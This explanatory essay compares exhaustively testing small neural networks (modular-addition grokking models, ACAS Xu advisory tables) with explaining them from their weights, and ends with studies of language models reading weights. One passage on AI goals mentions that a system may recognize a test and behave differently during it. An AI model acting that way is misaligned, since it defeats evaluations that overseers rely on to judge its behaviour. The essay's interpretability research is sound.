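# Testing a small neural network on every input versus explaining it from its weights

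## Networks small enough to test on every input

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. This process does not produce an explanation of how the trained network works.

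Researchers can study a small neural network behaviorally, by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs, or mechanistically, by examining its weights and the intermediate numbers it computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe behavioral testing as the default and define it as studying a network through input-output pairs on a finite test set. That set is normally a tiny part of all the inputs the network could receive, but a few research networks are small enough to test on every input. Because their behavior can be known completely, they are useful for examining what mechanistic study adds.

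### A network that adds modulo 113

To add two numbers modulo 113, we add them as usual and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. These pairs are the input domain, the set of all inputs the network can be given in the task.

Tasks of this kind go back to Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI. In *Grokking* (2022), they wrote an operation such as division modulo 97 as a table and trained a small network on some of the cells to fill in the rest. They represented each number as an abstract symbol with no digits or order, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the filled cells. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Their network, the running example here, is a transformer, the design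 behind today's chatbots, with only one layer.

A forward pass is one complete run of the network on one input. For the pair (100, 50), the input consists of the symbols 100, 50 and an equals sign. The network replaces each symbol with a list of 128 numbers, which it looks up in a table of weights called the embedding, and adds another list that marks the symbol's position. Four components called attention heads then carry information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. The result goes to 512 units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of what it receives, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit. The correct answer for (100, 50) is 37, so the network is right if the logit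 for 37 is higher than the other 112.

Accuracy is the share of inputs the network answers correctly:

accuracy = (number of pairs whose highest logit is the one for (a + b) mod 113) ÷ 12,769

Accuracy doesn't measure how far the correct answer's logit is above the others. If the correct answer is 37, one network may give it the highest logit by a wide margin and another by a narrow one, and both count as correct. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every input and still differ in nearly every logit.

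With the dimensions above, the network has about 226,000 weights. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on all the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same modulus and split, gives the counts as roughly 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs, which together cover every possible input.

The task became popular because of how the network learns it. The network soon answers all its training pairs correctly but does badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbs to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. Four years later, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still calls the task a key testbed for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes by examining its internals.

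### Sampling, enumerating, and reasoning from the weights

The usual way to support a claim that a network adds correctly modulo 113 is to test it on a sample of inputs. If it answers correctly on 1,000 pairs chosen at random from the 12,769 possible, a high error rate is very unlikely, but a network that is wrong on 36 pairs still has about a 5% chance of passing. That calculation assumes a random sample. Partway through training, a network can be right on all 3,830 of its training pairs and wrong on most of the others, so a test on the training pairs alone would show perfect accuracy. Barez and colleagues describe a version of this problem in large language models, whose training text can contain the questions later used to test them.

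A domain this small doesn't require sampling. Exhaustive evaluation, or enumeration, means running the network on every input in a finite domain to produce the complete table, the full list of inputs and outputs. This takes only a few lines of code, which the slides of Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) show for a similar small network. The code loops over all inputs, counts the correct outputs and divides by the number of inputs. This accuracy is exact, so it needs no confidence interval. The complete table lists what the network does, but computing accuracy also requires a specification, a precise statement of which output is correct for each input. For modular addition, the specification is one line of arithmetic.

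The remaining option is to argue from the network's structure. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds modulo 59, in which the attention heads give both numbers the same fixed share of attention. The input to the neurons is therefore built from the sum of two lists, one for each number, and swapping the numbers doesn't change that sum. So the logits for (17, 42) and (42, 17) must be identical, as they must for any other pair whose numbers are swapped. This can be shown without running the network, and it reduces a complete check from 3,481 forward passes to 1,770.

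That argument uses only the network's design. Other arguments use the learned values of the weights and establish much more. They build up a weight-derived account, which is a description of how the network computes its outputs, obtained from its weights rather than from its outputs. In a well-known account by Nanda and colleagues, the network places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Some accounts support proofs of accuracy that take less computation than running the network on every input.

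An explanation derived from a network's weights can be wrong about which answers the network gives, because it usually rests on approximations and may leave out part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness first among the limits of mechanistic analysis. A complete table of the network's answers cannot be wrong in this way, so where both are available, the table is the standard for checking the explanation.

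### How fast the number of inputs grows

Testing every input works for modular addition because each input is only two symbols long. The number of possible inputs is the number of distinct symbols raised to the power of the input's length, so longer inputs quickly become too numerous to test.

| Task | Input | Size of the input domain |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 59 | two numbers | 59² = 3,481 |
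| Addition modulo 113 | two numbers | 113² = 12,769 |
| Composing two rearrangements of five objects | two permutations | 120² = 14,400 |
| Finding the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 | four tokens | 64⁴ = 16,777,216 |
| Finding the largest of twenty numbers from 0 to 63 | twenty tokens | 64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁶ |

The permutation task comes from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Five objects can be arranged in 120 different orders, and the network has to work out which order results from applying one rearrangement and then another. Modular addition belongs to the same family of problems, which mathematicians call group composition.

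The last two rows come from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four tokens (input symbols), each an integer from 0 to 63, and ran every network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. The average accuracy was 0.9992. A network with exactly that accuracy is wrong on about 13,000 sequences, but it has about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on a random test of 1,000.

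Gross and colleagues stopped at four tokens because it was the longest length at which they could feasibly test every input. Checking one network this way takes about 2⁴⁷ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs). A fifth token raises this to about 2⁵⁴, and for inputs of five or more tokens they estimated accuracy from samples. At twenty tokens the full check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, by their estimate 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Most sentences people type into a chatbot are longer than twenty tokens, and a chatbot's vocabulary is far larger than 64 tokens. Language models have too many possible inputs to enumerate, and most requests have no full specification of the right output.

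Testing a network on every input requires a small domain, meaning few possible inputs. The size of the network matters much less. For *Small Enough to Know Everything*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Ootani (2026) trained networks of about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights on the same tiny tasks, each with on the order of a hundred possible inputs, and could run every input through all of them. At 50 million weights, looking at every weight was no longer practical. Very small networks with long inputs, such as those of Gross and colleagues with twenty-token inputs, have few enough weights to read in full but too many possible inputs to test. Modular addition is convenient because both the domain and the network are small, so a researcher can compare the complete table of inputs and outputs line by line with an account read from the weights.

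### What could an explanation add?

A complete table of the network's outputs gives its exact accuracy and its output on every input pair. An explanation of the network can at best match those answers, and it may get some of them wrong. Three other possible benefits of an explanation recur in the literature.

The complete table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 answers, or 113³ = 1,442,897 logits if it records those too. An explanation might be shorter than this table, but other short descriptions already exist. The network's 226,000 weights generate the whole logit table, and if the network is always right, "add and take the remainder" gives every answer in one line without mentioning the network. Yip and colleagues instead measure how much computation it takes to check the network's behavior on all inputs with the help of the explanation. By that measure, simply evaluating every input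 is a null interpretation that provides no understanding. This conclusion depends on how one chooses to define "understanding", and a person who wants only the accuracy figure has no reason to accept that definition.

Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical input-output behavior can carry out radically different computations. In the simplest case, one network has memorized its table cell by cell while another applies a rule. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 that learned the training cells but never generalized, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Testing on the held-out 5% revealed the memorization. Had the training set been the full table, a memorizer and a rule-follower could both have scored 100%, and the complete table of answers would not have distinguished them. It is not obvious that this difference matters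 when both networks are right on every input. If it does, the reason may be what happens when the network changes.

**Predictions when the weights change.** A complete table describes a network with one particular setting of its weights. If noise, deletion, editing or further training changes those weights, the table still describes only the original network. Barez and colleagues raise the same concern about deployed systems that keep learning from users, since test results apply to an earlier version. An explanation of how the weights produce the answers might predict which changes would do damage. But with only 12,769 input pairs, testing the changed network on all of them takes almost no compute, so the explanation is useful only if it makes the prediction before anyone changes the weights or covers many possible changes at once.

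The sections below test each of these three claims against experiments, proofs and theoretical arguments.

The outcome matters for claims about an AI system's goals, because people usually infer those goals from behavior, and Barez and colleagues warn that a system may recognize a test and behave differently during it. If studying the weights reveals something more even about a network whose every output is known, then even a long record of good behavior leaves open questions about goals that the weights might help settle. If it reveals nothing more, the only reason to look inside a network is to learn about situations nobody has tested.

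## What testing every input establishes

A complete table can prove a statement about every input in the domain, with nothing left to infer from a sample. If the modular addition network answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, the following statement has a proof, with one check for each pair it covers:

for every a and b from 0 to 112, the network's answer to (a, b) is (a + b) mod 113

Mathematicians call checking every case proof by exhaustion. The resulting table of inputs and outputs can also be used to answer later questions, as long as they concern only inputs and outputs. For example, a researcher can check whether swapping the two input numbers ever changes the network's answer. If the network is wrong on 36 pairs, the table lists all 36, so the researcher can see whether they are scattered or all contain the number 57. A later section discusses whether a complete table also determines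 a system's goal.

### What the proof depends on

Proof by testing every input compares each answer with the specification, so a mistake in the specification carries over into the conclusion. Even for modular addition, someone has to decide what the symbols mean. Power and colleagues note that, because their networks receive only abstract symbols, addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 (leaving out zero) are the same task with the symbols renamed. The same table of 96 × 96 = 9,216 answers can therefore be entirely correct for either operation, depending on which number each symbol stands for.

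The table also describes one set of weights run with one kind of arithmetic. Computers round after each operation, and different software and chips organize the same calculation differently, so their rounding errors can differ. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such differences among five implementations on ordinary processors and graphics chips. They then constructed slightly altered pictures that an implementation misclassified, even though a verification program had ruled out such errors. The program had not modeled the rounding accurately. Testing every input avoids this mistake because it uses the machine's real arithmetic, but the results are guaranteed only for the implementation tested. On another implementation, an answer that won by a tiny margin could change.

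Finally, the proof covers only the input domain. The modular addition network reads three symbols, each either one of the 113 numbers or the equals sign, so it can take 114³ = 1,481,544 different sequences. Only 12,769 of them have the form the task uses. The network would still produce an answer if an equals sign appeared where a number belongs, but the table doesn't include that case. This doesn't matter in the laboratory, where the experimenter controls the input, but it does for a system that takes its input from sensors or the public.

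### Held-out accuracy in grokking experiments

Generalization means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data. In grokking experiments the held-out set is the rest of the table, so researchers can measure generalization exactly.

Power and colleagues' best-known example is division modulo 97, which has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations because division by zero is impossible. They trained on a random half of these, 4,656 equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where one step is one adjustment of the weights. Accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of their inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used addition modulo 59 and trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs to speed up learning, which left about 700 for testing.

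Zhong and colleagues discarded the runs that didn't reach 100% on the held-out pairs. In most of machine learning, selecting networks by their test score inflates the score, because some networks do well by luck on the particular test examples. Selection can't inflate the score here, because the held-out pairs include every input the network wasn't trained on.

Testing every input gives an exact result for one trained network but not for the training method, because each run starts from different random weights. Power and colleagues repeated most of their experiments three times, and seven times when they measured how training time depends on the amount of data. They found that for the task of composing permutations, when the network trains on about 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of data lengthens the median time to generalize by 40–50%. That figure is an estimate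 from a handful of runs. Complete testing can prove that a particular network learned to add from 30% of the table, but the claim that such networks generally do so still relies on a sample.

### Enumerating the inputs to one layer

Zhong and colleagues also used enumeration to study part of a network. They trained a variant with fixed attention, the kind that Yip and colleagues later studied, so most of the difficult computation happens in the neurons. As a + b increases, the values entering the neuron layer rise and fall like a wave, and the values leaving it rise and fall twice as fast. According to Yip and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues established this by treating the layer as a black box and recording its outputs for every possible input. The next section explains why this doubling helps the network add.

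Testing every input shows exactly what the layer does on these 3,481 pairs. Yip and colleagues object that it gives no insight into how the layer does it. In their view, the resulting description is just the layer's own input-output table, so it compresses nothing. Checking it means running the layer on every input, which takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million, multiplications, because each of the 512 neurons reads 128 numbers. They wanted a check whose number of steps grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about 69,000 here, ignoring constant factors.

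The objection is partly right, because Zhong and colleagues did find a one-line formula for the outputs, which is far shorter than the table. But the evidence is no shorter, since the reason to believe that the layer follows the formula on a given pair is that they ran it on that pair. That is a good reason for 3,481 pairs, though it would not be available for a network with too many inputs to test them all.

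For a related network with no attention, Zhong and colleagues read the weights instead of treating the neurons as a black box. They followed one wave through 44 intermediate units, wrote out the sum that those units compute, and found that it closely matches a clean wave at double the frequency. To show why this happens, they gave a simpler case, |cos t| − |sin t|, which is approximately cos 2t. But they didn't explain why 44 units with irregular-looking weights add up to a nearly clean wave. Yip and colleagues explained this a year later by treating the sum as an approximate integral, which a later section covers along with the proofs.

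### A table of advisories for aircraft

Complete tables also have uses outside toy arithmetic. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, the system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers scored each advisory in advance for a large number of situations and stored the scores in a table. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe the table and the neural network they trained to replace it.

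Seven quantities describe a situation, including the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, the two speeds and the previous advisory. The table allows only certain values of each, which gives 120 million situations. It stores five scores for each situation, or 600 million numbers, and takes up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. The network has about 600,000 weights and takes up 2.4 MB. It took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so Julian and colleagues later divided the work among 45 small networks of about 11,000 weights each.

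When run on every situation in the grid, the large network preferred a different advisory from the table's in 2.02% of cases, or about 2.4 million situations. This figure is exact for the grid, like the accuracies in the grokking experiments.

But real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. The original system dealt with this by using the nearest point in the table. The network instead computes scores directly from the measured values. Its output is a continuous function made of many flat pieces, and it can bend between two neighboring grid points. It could recommend a weak left turn at both points and a strong right turn halfway between them, and testing every grid point would not reveal this.

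Evidence about inputs between the grid points has to come from another source, such as simulation. Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters with varied flight paths and noisy sensors. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. They suggest that the network did better because it interpolates more smoothly than the nearest-point rule. If so, the network's behavior between the grid points was, on average, an improvement on the table's. It also means that the table was not a correct specification in the sense that (a + b) mod 113 is. The grid test counted any advisory that differed from the table's as an error, even if it was safer. Julian and colleagues had to revise the table during the project because it too often signaled that an encounter was over and then resumed the alert.

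One way to make complete testing possible again is to round every measurement to the nearest grid value before it reaches the network, as Jia and Rinard (2021) do in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. The network then receives only grid points, so testing all of them covers everything the system can do. Jia and Rinard could not get the original training data, so they trained their own networks on a similar open-source table. For one combination of previous advisory and vertical timing, the grid has 860,672 points, and a single processor core ran their larger network on all of them in 0.87 seconds. A program that analyzed the network's internal computation took 171 seconds to check one safety property. Rounding adds about 2% to the network's running time. It also removes the smooth interpolation that Julian and colleagues credited for the better collision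 rate, although Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which the nearest-point rule was good enough.

Even with a finite domain, a table of the advisory for each input doesn't show whether the aircraft avoid each other, because an encounter lasts many seconds, the system gives a new advisory each second, and each turn changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters with the 45-network design. They started from every arrangement of two aircraft that counts as a near collision and worked backward, one second at a time, to see whether the system could have steered the aircraft into any of them. They made the problem easier than it is in reality by assuming that the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft obeyed every advisory at once.

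To keep the search finite, Bak and Tran also rounded the positions, speeds and headings. When the search found a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding. They usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case, the intruder started outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, and by the time it was close enough to trigger a turn, the slower aircraft could no longer get out of its way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder coming from behind, and the system turned it back into the intruder's path. Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained no collision.

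Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system never causes a collision when the aircraft's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The check covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They caution that a proof for the rounded system does not extend to the original one. Their results concern an early prototype, but any controller that acts repeatedly could give correct single answers and still produce an unsafe sequence of them.

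### What a right-or-wrong table leaves out

For a network that always adds correctly, a table that records only right or wrong contains 12,769 identical marks. Recording the logits also gives the margin of each answer, which indicates whether a difference in rounding could change it. Logits can also show changes during training that accuracy doesn't show. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, held-out accuracy stayed near chance for roughly the first 100,000 steps. The held-out loss, which is computed from the logits and grows as the network gives the correct answer less weight, rose for most of that period and then began to fall.

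Because its sensors are imperfect, the collision-avoidance system adds up the scores across several possible positions for the intruder. It also adjusts the scores before choosing an advisory, for example to avoid ending a strong turn too early. Julian and colleagues trained their network with extra penalties for errors that would change the top advisory, which widened the gap between the best score and the next best. Plots of the network's top advisory matched the table well, but the adjustments were now often too small to change its choice, and in simulation the aircraft reversed the direction of its turns more often than with the table. Including the adjustments in training fixed most of the problem, lowering the chance of a reversal in an encounter from 4.4% to 3.1%, against 2.7% for the table. Checking only the unadjusted top advisory at each grid point would have shown good agreement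 without revealing the problem.

Zhong and colleagues used the logits to distinguish two networks that add perfectly modulo 59, one with normal attention and the other with the fixed attention described above. For every pair of numbers, they recorded the logit of the correct answer. In the fixed-attention network, but not in the other, that logit depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers, so (10, 7) and (30, 27) get roughly the same value. They divided the typical spread of the logits among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs, and got 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the normal one. They concluded that the networks use different methods, which they named Pizza and Clock.

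They also tested a formula for each method against all 59³ = 205,379 logits of the fixed-attention network, after simplifying its embedding to isolate one of the waves it uses. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. Yip and colleagues report that without this simplification, the logits of Pizza networks are closer to the Clock formula. They trace this to additional waves at twice the main frequencies, which compensate for pairs that the Pizza method handles badly. In this case, comparing the formulas with every logit would have identified the wrong method, and the researchers had to look at the network's internal structure to find out why.

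## Reading the algorithm out of the weights

Nanda and colleagues analyzed the modular addition network component by component to find out how it adds. They called its method Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves. The network converts each number into a set of angles, adds the angles, and gives the highest score to the answer whose angles match the total.

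### Numbers as angles

Adding modulo 113 is like turning the hand of a clock with the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around its face. If the hand starts at 100 and turns 50 positions, it passes 0 and stops at 37. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

The network uses several clocks, each with its own frequency, a whole number k. On the clock with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, where 2π is a full turn, so adding 1 to a moves the hand k positions. Since 113 is prime, every number still has its own position. The paper's main network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, use three or four frequencies each, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31.

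The embedding represents the input a as 128 numbers. For every frequency k, these numbers encode cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the clock.

The network then has to get from the positions of a and b to the position of a + b. Two school identities do this, with x = 2πka/113 and y = 2πkb/113:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

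Computing the cosine and sine of a + b requires multiplying terms that depend on a by terms that depend on b, and a weighted sum alone can't multiply two inputs. The attention heads can, because each one multiplies the information it takes from a number by its attention to that number, which depends on both inputs. Two of the four heads form products this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two vary in opposite directions, so their variation cancels and together they just amplify all five waves. The neurons supply the remaining products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of sines and cosines at a single frequency account for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output.

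The last set of weights compares the total with each possible answer c, using one more identity:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) = cos(2πk(a + b)/113) · cos(2πkc/113) + sin(2πk(a + b)/113) · sin(2πkc/113)

For any particular c, the two factors that contain c are constants, so they can be stored as weights. Adding the results for the five frequencies gives the network's score for c:

logit for c ≈ the sum, over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, of αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

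Here αₖ is the strength of each wave, and it is positive. For the pair (100, 50) on the clock with frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees, which add up to 210.3 degrees. The answer, 37, is also at 210.3 degrees, so the cosine of the difference is 1, its maximum.

### Why the right answer wins

The formula gives the highest score to the correct answer for every pair. Let d = a + b − c. If c is the correct answer, d is 0 or 113, so every angle in the formula is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. If c is wrong, d is not a multiple of 113. No frequency k is a multiple of 113 either, and since 113 is prime, k · d can't be one. So no angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine is below 1. Since the strengths are positive, every wrong answer scores lower than the correct one.

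One frequency would be enough for this proof, but it would leave a very small margin over the nearest wrong answer. With one wave of strength 1, that margin is

1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015

and it is the same for every frequency, because on each clock some wrong answer always sits right next to the correct one. On the clock with frequency 14, that neighbor is 8 away from the right answer: for the pair (100, 50), the answer 45 scores 0.998 against 1 for 37.

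Adding waves helps because a wrong answer that is close to the right answer on one clock is usually far from it on another. The table gives each wave's value at several distances from the right answer, with every strength set to 1.

| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
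| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |
| 22 | −0.152 | 0.392 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 0.712 | 2.389 |

Of the 112 wrong answers, the two at distance 16 score highest, at 2.590, so the margin is 5 − 2.590 = 2.410. That is nearly half the maximum score, compared with about 0.15% of it with one wave. The trained network doesn't weight its waves equally. Nanda and colleagues' measurements give relative strengths of roughly 44, 42, 45, 67 and 64. With these strengths, the wrong answers at distance 22 score highest, and the margin is about half the maximum.

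Training rewards a network for a large margin between the correct logit and the rest. To get a margin of 10, a network using one wave would need a strength of about 6,500, while a network using five equal waves would need a strength of about 4 for each. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights and so discourages very large strengths.

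### Which steps came from the weights

Nanda and colleagues read only part of this account from the weights. For the rest, they ran the network on all 12,769 pairs and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | How good the fit is |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding encodes waves at a few frequencies | Weights | Only six frequencies have any real size, and later parts use five of them |
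| Each head's attention follows a wave | Weights | One wave accounts for 92–99% of the variation in each head's scores |
| The last weights hold sines and cosines of c | Weights | The five frequencies reproduce them with an error under 0.55% |
| Most neurons compute products at one frequency | Activations on all pairs | 433 of 512 neurons pass the 85% mark |
| The neurons together yield the sine and cosine of the total's angle | Activations on all pairs | 93–98% of the variation |
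| The logits are a sum of five waves | Logits on all pairs | 95% of the variation |

The weights show what goes into the neurons and how the network uses what comes out. The crucial multiplication happens largely inside the neurons, and the evidence for that step is a complete table of activations. Yip and colleagues criticize this and count the neuron layer in this work as a remaining black box. They explain that layer from the weights, but for the networks with fixed attention.

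Even the frequencies could have been found without the weights. When Nanda and colleagues broke the logits for all pairs into waves, all but twenty components were negligible, and those twenty all belonged to the same five frequencies. Someone with access only to the logits would therefore have found the five frequencies and the formula for the score. The final answers alone would not have been enough, because networks that use different frequencies give practically identical answers. Learning how the network produces the waves requires looking inside it, for example to see that the embedding holds the positions or that two heads do some of the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network depends on the five frequencies by removing them, which a later section covers along with similar experiments.

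### Compressing the table and compressing the computation

An explanation is supposed to be shorter than what it explains, which here could be the table of answers or the network itself. Each of the 12,769 answers is one of 113 numbers and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to write down, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. The rule "add modulo 113" replaces the table without examining the network's weights. The network is a poor way to compress the answers, because its 226,000 weights, at the usual 32 bits each, take up about 7.2 million bits, 83 times as much as the table.

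The explanation derived from the weights compresses the computation. The weights from the neurons to the logits form a grid of 113 × 512 = 57,856 numbers, which the explanation replaces with ten lists of 512 numbers and the formula for a sine and a cosine. That is about a tenth as many numbers. Five frequencies and five strengths reproduce 95% of the variation in the 1.4 million logits.

The account doesn't make the answers any shorter to write down, and a person who only wants sums modulo 113 is better off using the rule. But the rule only explains why 37 is the correct answer to (100, 50), not why this network gives it. The same explanation applies to a pocket calculator or to a network that has memorized every cell. The account explains that this network answers 37 because it is the only answer whose position matches the total on all five clocks. It also predicts which wrong answers come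 closest, in this case 15 and 59, each 22 away from 37. The rule doesn't rank wrong answers, and neither does the table unless it includes the logits.

The 5% of variation that the formula misses seems to be mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues used the formula's scores in place of the network's own, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula does the task slightly better than the network. This suggests that the formula captures the part of the network that solves the task. But it is an idealized version of the network, so finding the exact margin on a particular pair requires running the network itself.

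### Why it gets unseen pairs right

The main network also answers the pairs outside its training set correctly. The complete table shows that it does but not why. The explanation is that the network stores one position on each clock for each number and uses that position in every pair that contains the number. It can learn where 100 belongs from pairs like (100, 3) and where 50 belongs from pairs like (72, 50). The training set is 30% of the table, so each number appears first in about 34 training pairs and second in about 34. Once the positions are right, the proof above covers (100, 50) whether or not that pair was in the training data.

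That still leaves the question of why training led to clocks, since a memorized list would fit the training pairs just as well. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the answer lies in how much weight each solution needs. A memorized list grows with the number of training pairs, while the clocks cost the same however many pairs there are, so beyond some amount of data the clocks are cheaper. They present this as speculation, but several of their experiments fit it:

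- Without weight decay or another method of holding the network back, such as randomly switching off neurons during training, the networks never generalized.
- With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the networks had not generalized after 40,000 passes through the data. With 60% or more they generalized at once, without a memorizing stage.
- With modulus 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, memorizing is cheap. The networks generalized only after the researchers made weight decay five times stronger. With modulus 401, where 30% is about 48,000 pairs, they generalized immediately.

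Nanda and colleagues also used their explanation of the trained network to study earlier stages of training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, the clocks formed, although the loss on unseen pairs barely moved. Then weight decay removed the memorized part, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly. A test of the network's answers at pass 5,000 would have shown it failing on most unseen pairs, with no sign that a general method was forming. But the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had analyzed the trained network first. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually construct such measures by working backward from the end of training. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict when the drop will come.

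Varma and colleagues (2023), cited by Barez and colleagues, later used the idea of competing solutions to predict two effects, which they then observed. They treated grokking as a competition between a memorizing mechanism and a generalizing one that differ in how efficiently they use weight. In the first effect, ungrokking, a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too little data. In the second, semi-grokking, a network generalizes late and only partly. Neither effect can be predicted from a table of the trained network's answers.

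There is also a mathematical argument that training should favor waves over other general methods. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, summarize a theorem by Morwani and colleagues (2024) about networks with one layer of neurons that square their input. The theorem is about the maximum-margin solution, which puts the correct answer's score as far as possible above the highest wrong one for weights of a given overall size. Morwani and colleagues proved that this solution must have the structure that Chughtai and colleagues had observed in trained networks, which for modular addition means waves like the ones above. Training favors wide margins and weight decay keeps weights small, so together they push a network toward such a solution.

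The theorem doesn't apply directly to the network of Nanda and colleagues, which has attention heads and whose neurons set negative inputs to zero instead of squaring their inputs. It also describes the best possible solution, which a particular training run might not reach. Chughtai and colleagues' interpretation of networks trained on more complicated groups is disputed, as a later section discusses.

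### Language models as readers of weights

Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that a language model could do some of this work. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could name the game a small network had learned to play when given the network's raw weights. Critics objected that the report as a whole confused reading weights with writing programs that analyze or run a network. Two studies from the same month help to separate these abilities.

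Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained image-recognition networks of about 125,000 weights on five collections of pictures. Ahmed then pasted all the weights of one network as text into a fresh session with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which had to work out what kind of pictures the network had learned to classify. The model could not run code and had no calculator and no names for the classes.

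Opus 5.5 was good at local arithmetic. Some layers of these networks keep running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at every update. The model correctly inferred that one network had stopped after about three updates because its values were near 0.9³ = 0.729. Ahmed checked 164 of the values or small groups of values that the model quoted from the weights, and 162 were right.

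Opus 5.5 was much worse at saying what the numbers meant. Several networks had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with four vehicle classes and six animal classes. The model named the set and found the group of outputs that stood for vehicles. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to other output positions, which left the network's accuracy at 82%. The model found the group in its new place but still named the classes in the standard order, and it got all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted wrong. It also described a network that recognized types of land in satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos, and it labeled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed scrambled the weights, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though with less confidence.

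This is weak evidence against reading weights in general. Ahmed tested one model, mostly with single runs, and notes that following 125,000 weights by hand may be infeasible for any reader. But the errors do point to a limit on what a reader can learn from weights alone. Nanda and colleagues started out knowing which number each input symbol stood for. Without that knowledge, the weights would show the clocks but not which position to call 37. In an image network, a reader has to work out what an output means by tracing it back to patterns of pixels. The sessions reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the ones in between, so the names probably came from familiarity with famous data sets.

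Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, gave the language model a way to compute. They trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict death within a month in simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some networks they planted a relationship that medical knowledge would not suggest, such as a risk that starts to rise once a made-up laboratory value passes 6. GPT-6 Astra had to explain the network and write a simple formula that imitated it. A run succeeded if the formula contained the planted relationship in the right direction and with at least half its true size.

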